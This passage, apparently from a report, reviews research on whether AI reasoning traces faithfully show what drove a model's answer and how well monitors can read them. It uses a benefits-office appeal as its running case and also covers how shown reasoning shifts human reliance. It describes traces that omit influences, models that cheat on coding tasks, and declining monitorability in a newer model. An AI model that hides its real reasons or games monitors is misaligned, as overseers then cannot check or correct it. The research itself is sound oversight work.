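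Results for a leading commercial model are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, describes a test that varies the patient's stated opinion in health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of it. This influence was harder to detect than in the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when OpenAI compared traces of similar length. Oddly, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Neither the trace nor the final answer reliably contains everything in the other, which is a good reason to store both.

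Zaman and Srivastava object to the way researchers interpret the hint test. A trace compresses a large computation into a short text, so a missing hint may mean that the trace is incomplete, not that the reasons it gives are false. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, where at least 80% of the traces failed the test for every dataset and type of hint. They then ran other tests on the failed traces. One replaced the whole trace with three dots, which should change the answer if the trace contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. Another test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one of the models, at least half of the traces that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer.

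They also sampled the same question many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or a line of metadata, extra attempts made little difference. They conclude only that the absence of hint words doesn't by itself prove that a trace is unfaithful, which seems right.

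Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it remains dangerous. The objection that these tests overstate the problem helps less in an appeal than it might seem to, because the office has only one trace, from July. If that trace omits the caseworker's remark, it doesn't help the reviewer that one of fifteen further attempts might have included it. The objection is still a reason not to dismiss the rest of the trace as irrelevant to the model's answer after finding out about the remark.

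A high score shows only that a model tends to mention one kind of planted influence, not whether the other steps in the trace affected the answer or whether the trace covers influences that nobody thought to plant.

### Measuring which steps mattered

Even a trace that mentions all the right factors can contain hundreds of steps, and the hint test gives only one verdict for the whole text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure each step separately. They cut the trace off just before a step, have the model continue from there many times, and count how often it ends up at its original answer. Then they do the same with the step included. The importance of the step is the difference:

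A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here s is the question plus all the text before the step, and a is the step itself. V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s,a) is the same probability after the step is added. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, where A is called the advantage.

In one trace about a competition geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for an error. The first time, it wrote that the set-up of the problem might be wrong and that it would check again. This changed nothing, so A was about zero. Later it wrote that the coordinates of one point might be wrong, and it found a wrong sign there. The chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct, rose from about 52% to about 94%, so A was 0.42. With 50 continuations at each point, as in Du and colleagues' main experiments, this would be a rise from 26 matching answers to 47. The two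 steps begin in almost the same words, and a reader would have no obvious reason to think that only the second affected the answer.

Such decisive steps are rare. Du and colleagues count a step as consequential if they can be at least 95% confident that it moved the probability by more than ten percentage points. For the smallest model they studied, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set met this standard with thinking mode off, and the share was even lower with it on.

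The researchers then asked language models to find the consequential steps by reading the traces. The score combines how many of the flagged steps were right with how many of the right steps were flagged. Guessing scores about 0.02, and a perfect judge would score only about 0.6 because the labels are estimates. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that maximum. Judges the researchers trained for the task did much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer, scoring 0.28 to 0.30, but scored only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a correct one. When the trained judges named just the top 0.5% of steps, 55% to 60% of their picks were right on traces with wrong answers and 8% to 16% on traces with correct answers.

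Du and colleagues point out that the better result on wrong answers may be partly an artefact, because wrong answers often appeared suddenly where the model stated its result, a point that is easy to guess. The models that wrote the traces were also small (up to 8 billion parameters), the main tasks were mathematical, and the judges were language models. Separate experiments test how well people find mistakes in reasoning. Still, a reviewer who calls a line in the July trace the turning point is making the kind of guess that trained judges mostly got wrong.

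A step with a low value of A may still be necessary. If a model can reliably work out a logical expression, it will get to the right result from any point in its trace, and every step will have an importance of zero. The steps score zero because the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint. They took 100 accounts of personal conduct where there was a strong consensus that the author was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. A small Qwen model sided with the author in 37% of cases without the cue and 95% with it. Of the traces written without the cue, 58% contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% of those written with it. When the cue was present, the reasoning mostly stopped affecting the answer, including steps that openly mentioned the cue. A trace can therefore pass the hint test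 and still have had almost no effect on the answer. This is a reason for the benefits office to keep the caseworker's opinion out of the request if it wants the assistant's reasoning to affect the answer.

### Why hard tasks make traces more informative

Whether a trace influences the model's answer or is mostly decoration depends heavily on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took traces that had led to correct answers, altered one step (by changing a 2 to a 7, for instance), deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. A wrong answer meant the written step had probably influenced the model, while a right answer meant the model had either ignored the change or noticed and corrected it. The table gives the share of altered traces that ended in a wrong answer.

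| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The type of alteration differed between the tasks, so Jia and Mu also made the same kind of numerical change to hard multi-step arithmetic. In that test, 64.5% of Gemma's traces went wrong, compared with 3.9% in school mathematics. The third model, which was trained for reasoning, is a partial exception because it recovered from altered steps far more often and its results don't rise steadily with difficulty.

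Some of the percentages are too high. People who labelled a random sample attributed 24% of the hard-reasoning cases to the altered step, while the automatic method had counted 44%. The tasks still ranked in the same order. The experiment also tests only half of faithfulness, namely whether the text drives the answer, and not whether the text matches what went on inside the model.

How hard a task is depends on the model. Comparing a payroll extract with a benefit file is easy for a current assistant, so the reasoning in the July trace may well have played no part in its answer. If the claim had depended on six interacting rules about household income over two tax years, the assistant would more likely have needed to write out its working, and the trace would be better evidence of how it reached its answer.

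OpenAI's researchers aim for monitorability, a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Monitorability is the ability of a monitor, usually another model, to predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long multiplication in which the model never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but anyone who knows the multiplication table can follow it. Monitoring fails when the trace leaves out information that the monitor can't fill in, or includes it in a form that the monitor can't understand.

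OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change something in the model's situation and test whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest concern a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier. This is probably the best evidence that traces contain information about what a model is doing. The notable exception was a test of whether models go along with the user's view, which is the influence a caseworker's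 casual remark would have. Monitors did poorly on that test.

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it writes shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Some traces are empty or nearly empty. The gap largely closed on several tests when Astra reasoned at greater length, but not on the test with patients' opinions or on one about destructive actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing any reasoning. Sol could do the same only for problems that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that the estimate may be inflated if similar problems were in the training data. It also found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier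 models and had more phrases of unclear meaning.

These results are consistent with Jia and Mu's. If traces are informative mainly when the model needs them, and stronger models need them for fewer tasks, the traces of routine office decisions will probably become less informative as assistants improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the trace.

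### What a reviewer can infer, and how to test it

A mention in a trace is better evidence than an omission. If the July trace refers to the caseworker's remark, the reviewer knows that the assistant had the remark and wrote about it, but not how much it affected the answer. Models often omit influences of this kind, so the reviewer learns very little if the trace doesn't mention the remark, and even less if a trace summary doesn't.

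| What the reviewer wants to conclude | What the trace alone supports | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant searched the file and found no report | A good lead | The software's own log of the search |
| The missing report led to the recommendation | A reasonable hypothesis | Adding a report to the file and running the case again |
| The claimant's nationality played no part | Nothing | Changing the nationality and running the case again |
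| A self-check halfway through settled the matter | Nothing, if the only evidence is its wording | Resampling from before and after the self-check |
| The argument for recovery is a good one | The reviewer can judge this directly | Checking each premise against its source |

Changing an input is the most practical of these tests, because it needs no access to the trace. The reviewer compares how often the assistant recommends recovery with and without the change:

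effect = p₁ − p₀

Suppose the assistant recommends recovery in 27 of 30 runs on the original July file, and in 3 of 30 once a note of the March call is added. Then p₀ is 0.9, p₁ is 0.1 and the effect is −0.8, so the missing note made a large difference, whatever the trace contained. If the assistant still recommended recovery in 26 of 30 runs with the note added, the reason given in the trace would seem to have had little influence, and the reviewer should look for another cause, perhaps in the office's instructions. The test must use the same model version and settings as in July. Someone must also know what to change, and can look for candidates in the trace.

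An auditor who does this for two hundred cases will find some large differences by chance. Guan and colleagues had this problem in their own evaluations, where an apparent fall in monitorability during training turned out to be noise. They now split the runs for each case. With 30 runs on each side, they use 18 to decide whether there is an effect worth measuring and the other 12 to measure it, so that chance results in the first group can't inflate the measurement. An auditor checking for discrimination by nationality could do the same.

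Du and colleagues' resampling method requires a readable trace and a model that can continue from the middle of it. An office can do this with an open model on its own machines, but not with an encrypted trace. Testing every step of a 100-step trace with 50 continuations per step would take about 5,000 runs, while testing only the disputed step would take about 100. The reviewer could also rewrite a step, as Jia and Mu did. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is unusual rather than because the step was important.

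Asking the assistant about its reasoning takes less effort than the other tests but is less reliable. OpenAI tried follow-up questions, such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint, while the model could still see its original trace. Monitors gained more from reading the new reasoning behind the reply than from the reply alone. These results are preliminary, and an office that gets only summaries would usually have to rely on the less informative replies. A reviewer can use these after-the-fact explanations as leads for the other tests.

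The reviewer should check sources first, because this takes little effort and may settle the appeal, although it shows nothing about what caused the recommendation. The reviewer looks for the record behind each factual claim in the trace. In the July trace, only the claim that the claimant failed to report the change has no record behind it, so the reviewer checks the phone log.

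## How seeing the reasoning changes what people decide

In July the caseworker must decide whether to send a draft notice. An appeal reviewer can rerun the case and check the phone log, but the caseworker has only the draft, a recommendation and perhaps the assistant's reasoning on her screen. Researchers study decisions like hers by giving some people the AI's advice alone and others the same advice with reasons, then comparing what they decide.

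### Agreement and two kinds of mistake

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the person's final choice matches the AI's. It doesn't take into account whether the AI was correct, so it can't show whether the person was right to agree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, therefore distinguishes accepting wrong advice (overreliance) from rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). It also separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a caseworker can distrust an assistant and still follow its advice because she has a long queue of cases.

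Suppose she gets 100 recommendations, each either to recover money or to leave the claim alone. She agrees with 80 when she sees only the advice and with 90 when she also sees the reasoning. The table shows how this might turn out with a more accurate and a less accurate assistant. Rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision.

| Assistant | What she sees | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
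|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 90 of 100 cases | Advice only | 75 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 80 |
| Right in 90 of 100 cases | Advice and reasoning | 84 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 88 |
| Right in 70 of 100 cases | Advice only | 65 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 80 |
| Right in 70 of 100 cases | Advice and reasoning | 67 of 70 | 23 of 30 | 74 |

Agreement rises by ten points with both assistants. With the more accurate one she makes eight more correct decisions, and with the less accurate one she makes six fewer. If r is the number of extra right recommendations she accepts and w the number of extra wrong ones, then:

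change in agreement = r + w

change in correct decisions = r − w

An assistant that is often wrong gives the person making the decision more wrong advice to accept. But its overall accuracy matters less than which of them is right when they disagree. An assistant can be right in 90% of cases and still be wrong in most of the cases where the person knows something it doesn't.

Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured whether people could tell right advice from wrong. Interventions such as adding explanations had a positive effect in seven of them, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the results are weak evidence of how experienced staff behave.

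### A hiring task with private knowledge

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied decisions in which people had information the AI lacked. They recruited 752 people online to play hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined who should be hired. The formula gave personality fit the most weight (1.5, against 1 for education and 1.2 for experience), but the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received that score.

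1. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and did a short training exercise.
2. In Phase I they judged 20 candidates using education and experience, the same information that the AI had. For each candidate they made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.
3. In Phase II they judged another 20 candidates in the same way, but could now see personality fit too. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this score.

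Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final. They got no feedback on their answers between rounds, so they couldn't learn from experience how good the AI was.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of about 250. One group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. Another saw one paragraph of reasoning that ended in the recommendation, and the third saw a longer text with three lines of argument. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality score and less accurate than people with it. A sensible participant would therefore rely on the AI in Phase I, when she didn't have the score, and on her own judgement in Phase II, when she did.

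| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, Phase I | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, Phase II | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from Phase I to Phase II | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups followed the AI less in Phase II, so they evidently understood that it was missing something. But people who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than those who didn't, or slightly less than one extra agreement per person over 20 candidates. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference to agreement.

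Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning led people to trust the AI too much and make less use of what they alone knew. "Crowds out" is a strong phrase for an effect of this size, because every group gained at least 15 points from the extra score, and the groups that saw reasoning gained 11% to 18% less than the group that did not. The paper also uses agreement to measure trust, though agreement measures reliance.

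### Whether the smaller gain means worse decisions

The gain is the difference between two phases, so a group can gain less because it finished lower or because it started higher. The groups that saw reasoning may have started higher, since the paper describes modest accuracy gains from reasoning when people and the AI had the same information. If the brief-reasoning group led the no-reasoning group by 2.0 points in Phase I, the two groups would have finished Phase II level. The extensive-reasoning group would have needed a lead of 3.2 points.

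The agreement rates suggest that the leads were smaller than that. In Phase I, agreement was 1.3 points higher with brief reasoning than with none, and 2.0 points higher with extensive reasoning. If the reasoning didn't reduce how often people accepted wrong advice in that phase, accuracy can't have risen by more than agreement did. On that assumption, the final decisions in Phase II were at least 0.7 points less accurate with brief reasoning than with none, and at least 1.2 points less accurate with extensive reasoning. If reasoning did help people reject wrong advice in Phase I, the leads could have been larger and the losses in Phase II smaller or absent.

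The set-up of the task also supports the paper's interpretation. When two parties choose between two options, the more accurate party is right in most of their disagreements. The task was designed so that the AI was more accurate in Phase I and the participant was more accurate in Phase II. Extensive reasoning led to about 18% fewer disagreements than no reasoning in Phase I, and about 19% fewer in Phase II. People apparently deferred to the AI about as readily when they were usually right as when they were usually wrong. Extensive reasoning therefore probably made decisions slightly worse in Phase II.

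It is less clear how far this applies to the benefits office. In the experiment, the private knowledge was a number on the screen beside the other two scores. The caseworker has to remember a phone call from four months earlier. A confident argument might make her less likely to think of it, or a line about the missing report might remind her, but the experiment didn't test either effect. About six in ten participants had some hiring experience, but the task gave them little chance to use it.

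The participants also didn't read real traces. The researchers had a language model rewrite Gemini's original reasoning. For the extensive version, they told it to give three alternative reasons for the final decision, in the first person, as if working it out at that moment. For the brief version, they told it to write a single paragraph that ended in a clear decision and to avoid wording such as "difficult to decide". Any hesitation in the original probably disappeared. The extensive version in particular was close to an after-the-fact explanation written in the style of a trace.

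In a sample case from the paper, the brief text recommends against a candidate because an earlier applicant with the same experience and much better education had been rejected. It doesn't mention that the ten past decisions also include an applicant with that better education and even less experience who was hired, which makes the precedent look weak. A full trace with its false starts might have been less persuasive. The experiment is probably better evidence about trace summaries than about full traces.

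### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the supporting details that chatbots include in their answers, whether or not they are faithful. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself.

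In one experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Adding either made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The caseworker would therefore be less likely to ask the assistant whether it had searched the call log.

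Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. People accepted wrong answers less often with these explanations than with consistent ones or with none. The contradictions arose naturally in the models' responses, so the questions that produced them may have differed in other ways too. Still, the result is a reason to worry about summaries that tidy up a model's reasoning, because removing a contradiction also removes a warning that readers can use.

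People could check the answers to this experiment's questions in public sources. In the benefits case, a link to the payroll extract would confirm that the claimant's wages rose in March, which might make the whole recommendation look better supported. But the weak step is a different one, and a source would help with that step only if the assistant had searched the call log and linked to it.

### Written justifications in a real competition

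*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the first round of a competition on health equity, 72 expert and 156 community screeners judged whether 48 entries met the minimum standard. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or with both a recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions.

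Screeners who received GPT-4's advice, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those who received none. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, or rejecting it on objective grounds. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often if they also saw the rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts, which suggests that experience alone does little to protect screeners from being swayed by the AI.

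The researchers have since revised their account of whether the advice improved decisions. A conference version covering 3,002 decisions, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reported that AI advice led to better screening than no advice, with or without a rationale. Adding the rationale made people comply more but did not improve their decisions further. In the latest version, as described by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with a rationale did not. People who saw a rationale were especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more entries that an expert panel wanted to advance.

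Most of the AI's influence seems to have come from the recommendation itself. The consultancy Okoone reports in *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* that people agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75% of the time whether or not its advice included a rationale, compared with 54% for people who saw no advice. If those second-hand figures are right, the rationale had little effect on how often people followed the AI overall and mainly changed which recommendations they followed. In this study, a "wrong" recommendation is one that four experts disagreed with, since nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

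Other recent work finds that explanations affect reliance more than accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by more or less persuasive narratives. The narratives somewhat increased reliance on the AI, but accuracy stayed about the same however persuasive they were, and some early evidence suggested that the more persuasive ones made decisions worse. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions with AI help. In some situations, explanations appeared to do more harm than good.

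### Why the reasoning persuades people

One possible mechanism is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A caseworker who reads "recover $640" before she opens the file may look only for reasons to adjust that answer. In the hiring experiment, participants had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, which rules out the simplest form of anchoring. All three groups saw a recommendation, so the recommendation alone can't explain why the groups with reasoning agreed more often.

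Lane and colleagues' screeners didn't have to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, so anchoring could explain much of the AI's overall influence on them. It can't easily explain the additional effect of the rationale, because the comparison group saw the same kind of recommendation without one. Kim and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without explanations rules out anchoring for the same reason.

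People may also treat visible reasoning as a sign that the AI is competent, without weighing the argument. In the hiring experiment, one paragraph of reasoning had about as much effect as three, which fits this idea fairly well and counts against the theory that people simply take length as a sign of quality. The group shown no reasoning still saw the "AI is thinking" message, so knowing that the AI reasons isn't enough to produce the effect. That group also waited as long as the brief-reasoning group, so the delay can't explain the difference between those two groups either.

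The argument itself may also change people's minds. A participant who reads that a better-educated applicant was rejected has a reason to reconsider, even if a weak one. Chen and colleagues can't separate this effect from the appearance of competence, because no group in their experiment saw reasoning irrelevant to the candidate. An experiment on deceptive AI explanations of news headlines, summarised by the MIT Media Lab, came closer to testing this. Explanations with no logical connection to the headline changed people's beliefs less than logically connected ones. Together with Kim and colleagues' finding on contradictions, this suggests that people pay some attention to content. That attention wouldn't protect the caseworker, because the July trace is relevant and consistent despite its weak inference.

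Lane and colleagues suggest in the latest version of their paper that people read the rationale instead of checking the entry themselves. Effort may be part of the reason. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. In one reading experiment, checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people tended to accept the AI's decision. Mouse-tracking data from the MIT Solve competition also fit this account. Screeners who clicked more while considering an objective reason for rejection were more likely to overrule the AI, particularly when they had a rationale. But this is a correlation, and the screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted the advice.

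Seeing an AI's reasoning can affect what people write as well as what they choose. In *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Buck, Knehr and colleagues, 2025), participants gave an AI feedback on how it had classified images. When they saw the AI's explanation, their feedback came to resemble its reasoning. A caseworker who writes down her reasons after reading a trace may likewise repeat the assistant's argument in her own words, and a later reader of the decision record could mistake this for independent support.

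### When following the advice more often is a benefit

If the AI is usually right when people disagree with it, getting them to agree more often improves decisions. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a contest in which AI models and 346 experienced managers compared pairs of ventures, drawn from 30 new ones on the fundraising site Kickstarter, and predicted which would raise more money. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked nearly four in five pairs correctly, while the best human forecasters managed about three in five. Combined human and AI forecasts were less accurate than the AI's alone.

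The lead researcher, Felipe Csaszar, told the University of Michigan that the experiment was limited to a specific setting. It also pooled separate forecasts, so it doesn't show what happens when a person reads an AI's reasoning and then decides. But it shows that human involvement can make decisions worse, so an office shouldn't treat every drop in agreement with the AI as an improvement. In Phase I of the hiring experiment, people also did slightly better when they followed the AI more.

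In the latest version of the MIT Solve study, a recommendation alone improved decisions, but adding a rationale removed the improvement. This finding is a stronger argument for giving advice than for showing the reasoning behind it.

Reasons can also help people use what they know. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with AI predictions of default risk. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule its profit-maximising recommendation. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. The gain in accuracy makes sense, because people need to know what an AI has already considered before they can work out what to add. In the benefits case, the line about the missing report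 gives the caseworker that information.

Whether showing the reasoning improves accuracy overall depends partly on how often caseworkers know something important that the assistant doesn't. Suppose an office had the same 3.2-point difference in gains as the extensive-reasoning group, and showing the reasoning improved accuracy by one point in ordinary cases. It would then reduce accuracy by 2.2 points in cases where the caseworker had such knowledge. Showing the reasoning would still produce more correct decisions in total if those cases made up less than about 31% of the caseload. The share is probably lower in most offices.

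But that total treats all errors alike. The extra errors would fall on people whose circumstances never reached the file, like the claimant who phoned in March. A human decision-maker can add the most in these cases. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar at a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers saw an AI's recommendation before deciding on applications, and they added more profit over the recommendation when they collected and used more "soft" information about the borrower. A more capable model won't remove this advantage unless somebody gives it the information.

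## Whether reading the reasoning helps people find mistakes

A persuasive trace would do less harm if reading it also helped people notice its mistakes. The weak inference in the July trace is written out, but a caseworker might not notice it. Researchers have recently tested whether reading the reasoning helps people find mistakes, using law-school questions, arithmetic problems and moral judgements.

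### Scores, self-estimates and trust

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, an entrance test for American law schools. Participants had to consult an AI chat beside the questions at least once for each question. Some saw only the AI's answer, some saw a full trace before the answer, and others saw a summary of the trace together with the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI, working alone, got five out of ten right.

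| | Answer only | Full trace | Trace summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Average estimate of own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The researchers had predicted that both kinds of trace would raise scores, but neither did. People with summaries scored about the same as people with answers alone, and people with full traces scored about 0.7 points lower. The AI itself got five out of ten questions right; the answer-only group got 1.18 more right than that, and the full-trace group 0.46 more. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether having the AI helped.

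All three groups believed they had got about eight questions right. People's estimates were almost unrelated to their real scores, with a correlation of about 0.1 or less in each group (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The full-trace group overestimated the most because it scored lower than the others but gave similar estimates. People who said they plan and monitor their own thinking when they use AI overestimated slightly more than others, so an office probably can't find its best reviewers by asking staff how critically they read.

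Fernandes and colleagues attribute the overestimation partly to ease of reading. People tend to feel they have understood a text that reads smoothly, whether or not they have. Someone who follows a well-ordered trace may then credit herself with the reasoning. Both trace groups rated the chat as more interesting and enjoyable than the answer-only group did, and people who enjoyed it more also overestimated more. Trust didn't predict overestimation once the analysis accounted for enjoyment.

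The evidence for this account is fairly weak. In the study's statistical model, enjoyment accounts for only about 0.14 of the extra 0.70 points by which the full-trace group overestimated its score. People also rated the chat after estimating their scores, so they may have liked it more because they thought they had done well. And about a tenth of the full-trace group complained that the traces were long or confusing, so not everyone found them easy to read.

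People's descriptions of how they used the AI suggest that many of them weren't checking it at all. In the full-trace group, 35% relied on it as their main source of answers and another 31% let it guide them through the problem. Only 21% worked out an answer themselves and then compared it with the AI's reasoning, versus 29% in the summary group.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a trace's length. The full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open models, while the other two groups used GPT-5. Both models scored five out of ten on these questions, but their writing may have differed in clarity and tone. People in the full-trace group also saw the answer only if they pressed a button after the trace. The researchers argue that this pause should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the low scores more striking. It could equally have left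 some people trying to extract an answer from a long text. Compared with answers alone, summaries raised trust without raising scores, and this comparison is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5.

### Preferred formats and useful formats

Unlike the people in that experiment, the 50 participants in a study by Lim and colleagues had to look for errors. The researchers recruited them through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it had solved correctly in every format. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Participants either named the faulty step, chose "no error" or said that they couldn't tell.

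| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Error noticed | Error located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 92% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 96% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 92% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 96% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 93% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
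| Direct answer | 6% | 96% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The "located" column covers only readers who named a step. A false alarm means that the reader of a sound text reported an error or couldn't rule one out.

Plans and smaller questions together received 48% of the votes for the most helpful format, but readers of plain steps located the error most often and raised the fewest false alarms. Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong in every format, so the formats differed mainly in whether readers could locate the error. This matters in the benefits office because a caseworker who knows which step is wrong also knows which record to open.

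Each percentage is based on only about 25 readings, with somewhat more for the majority-vote format. Readers raised false alarms in 2 of 26 readings with plain steps and 5 of 24 with smaller questions, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap in locating errors between plain steps (21 of 22) and plans (12 of 21) is much harder to attribute to chance. Readers located errors almost as often with smaller questions as with plain steps, so added structure doesn't always make errors harder to locate.

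These readers had several advantages over the caseworker. They read texts that averaged about four steps, and they could tell from the wording of the task that there might be an error. Each person also saw all six versions of a problem, some sound and some flawed, and could spot an error by comparing them. The caseworker gets a single trace, possibly hundreds of steps long, with no warning that it might contain an error.

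Participants also rated whether they would verify the reasoning before making a real decision, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (not at all). Direct answers averaged 1.84, and the other formats averaged between 2.30 and 2.64. The plan format had the highest average, so participants were least inclined to check it, even though they often couldn't find the error in it.

### Why missing steps escape notice

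A wrong calculation appears in the written reasoning, where a reader can find it, but the fault in the July trace is an omission. The trace doesn't mention that a report might not have reached the file. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of fault in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed 800 people one case each, with a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

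Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts. A reader can point to the two statements that contradict each other, but she can notice a missing step only by thinking of something that isn't in the text. Missing steps were also the most common fault when the researchers examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

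At these rates, it means little that a reader found nothing wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 traces lack an important step. A reader would flag about 4 of those 10, along with about 14 of the 90 sound ones, so most of her objections would be mistaken. She would pass the other 82, of which 6 would have the fault. Before she read a trace, the chance that it had the fault was 10%. After she has passed it, the chance is still about 7%:

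P(fault | passed) = (0.10 × 0.606) / (0.10 × 0.606 + 0.90 × 0.845) ≈ 0.07

If the faults were contradictions, her approval would bring the chance down to about 4%.

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29), as were people who trusted the system (−0.45). The researchers asked about errors first, so finding one may have led people to disagree with the verdict, and the correlations don't establish that agreement makes people careless. The verdicts themselves provide better evidence, because the researchers made half of them contradict the label that human annotators had given the case. The table gives the share of readers who reported an error.

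| Reasoning | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

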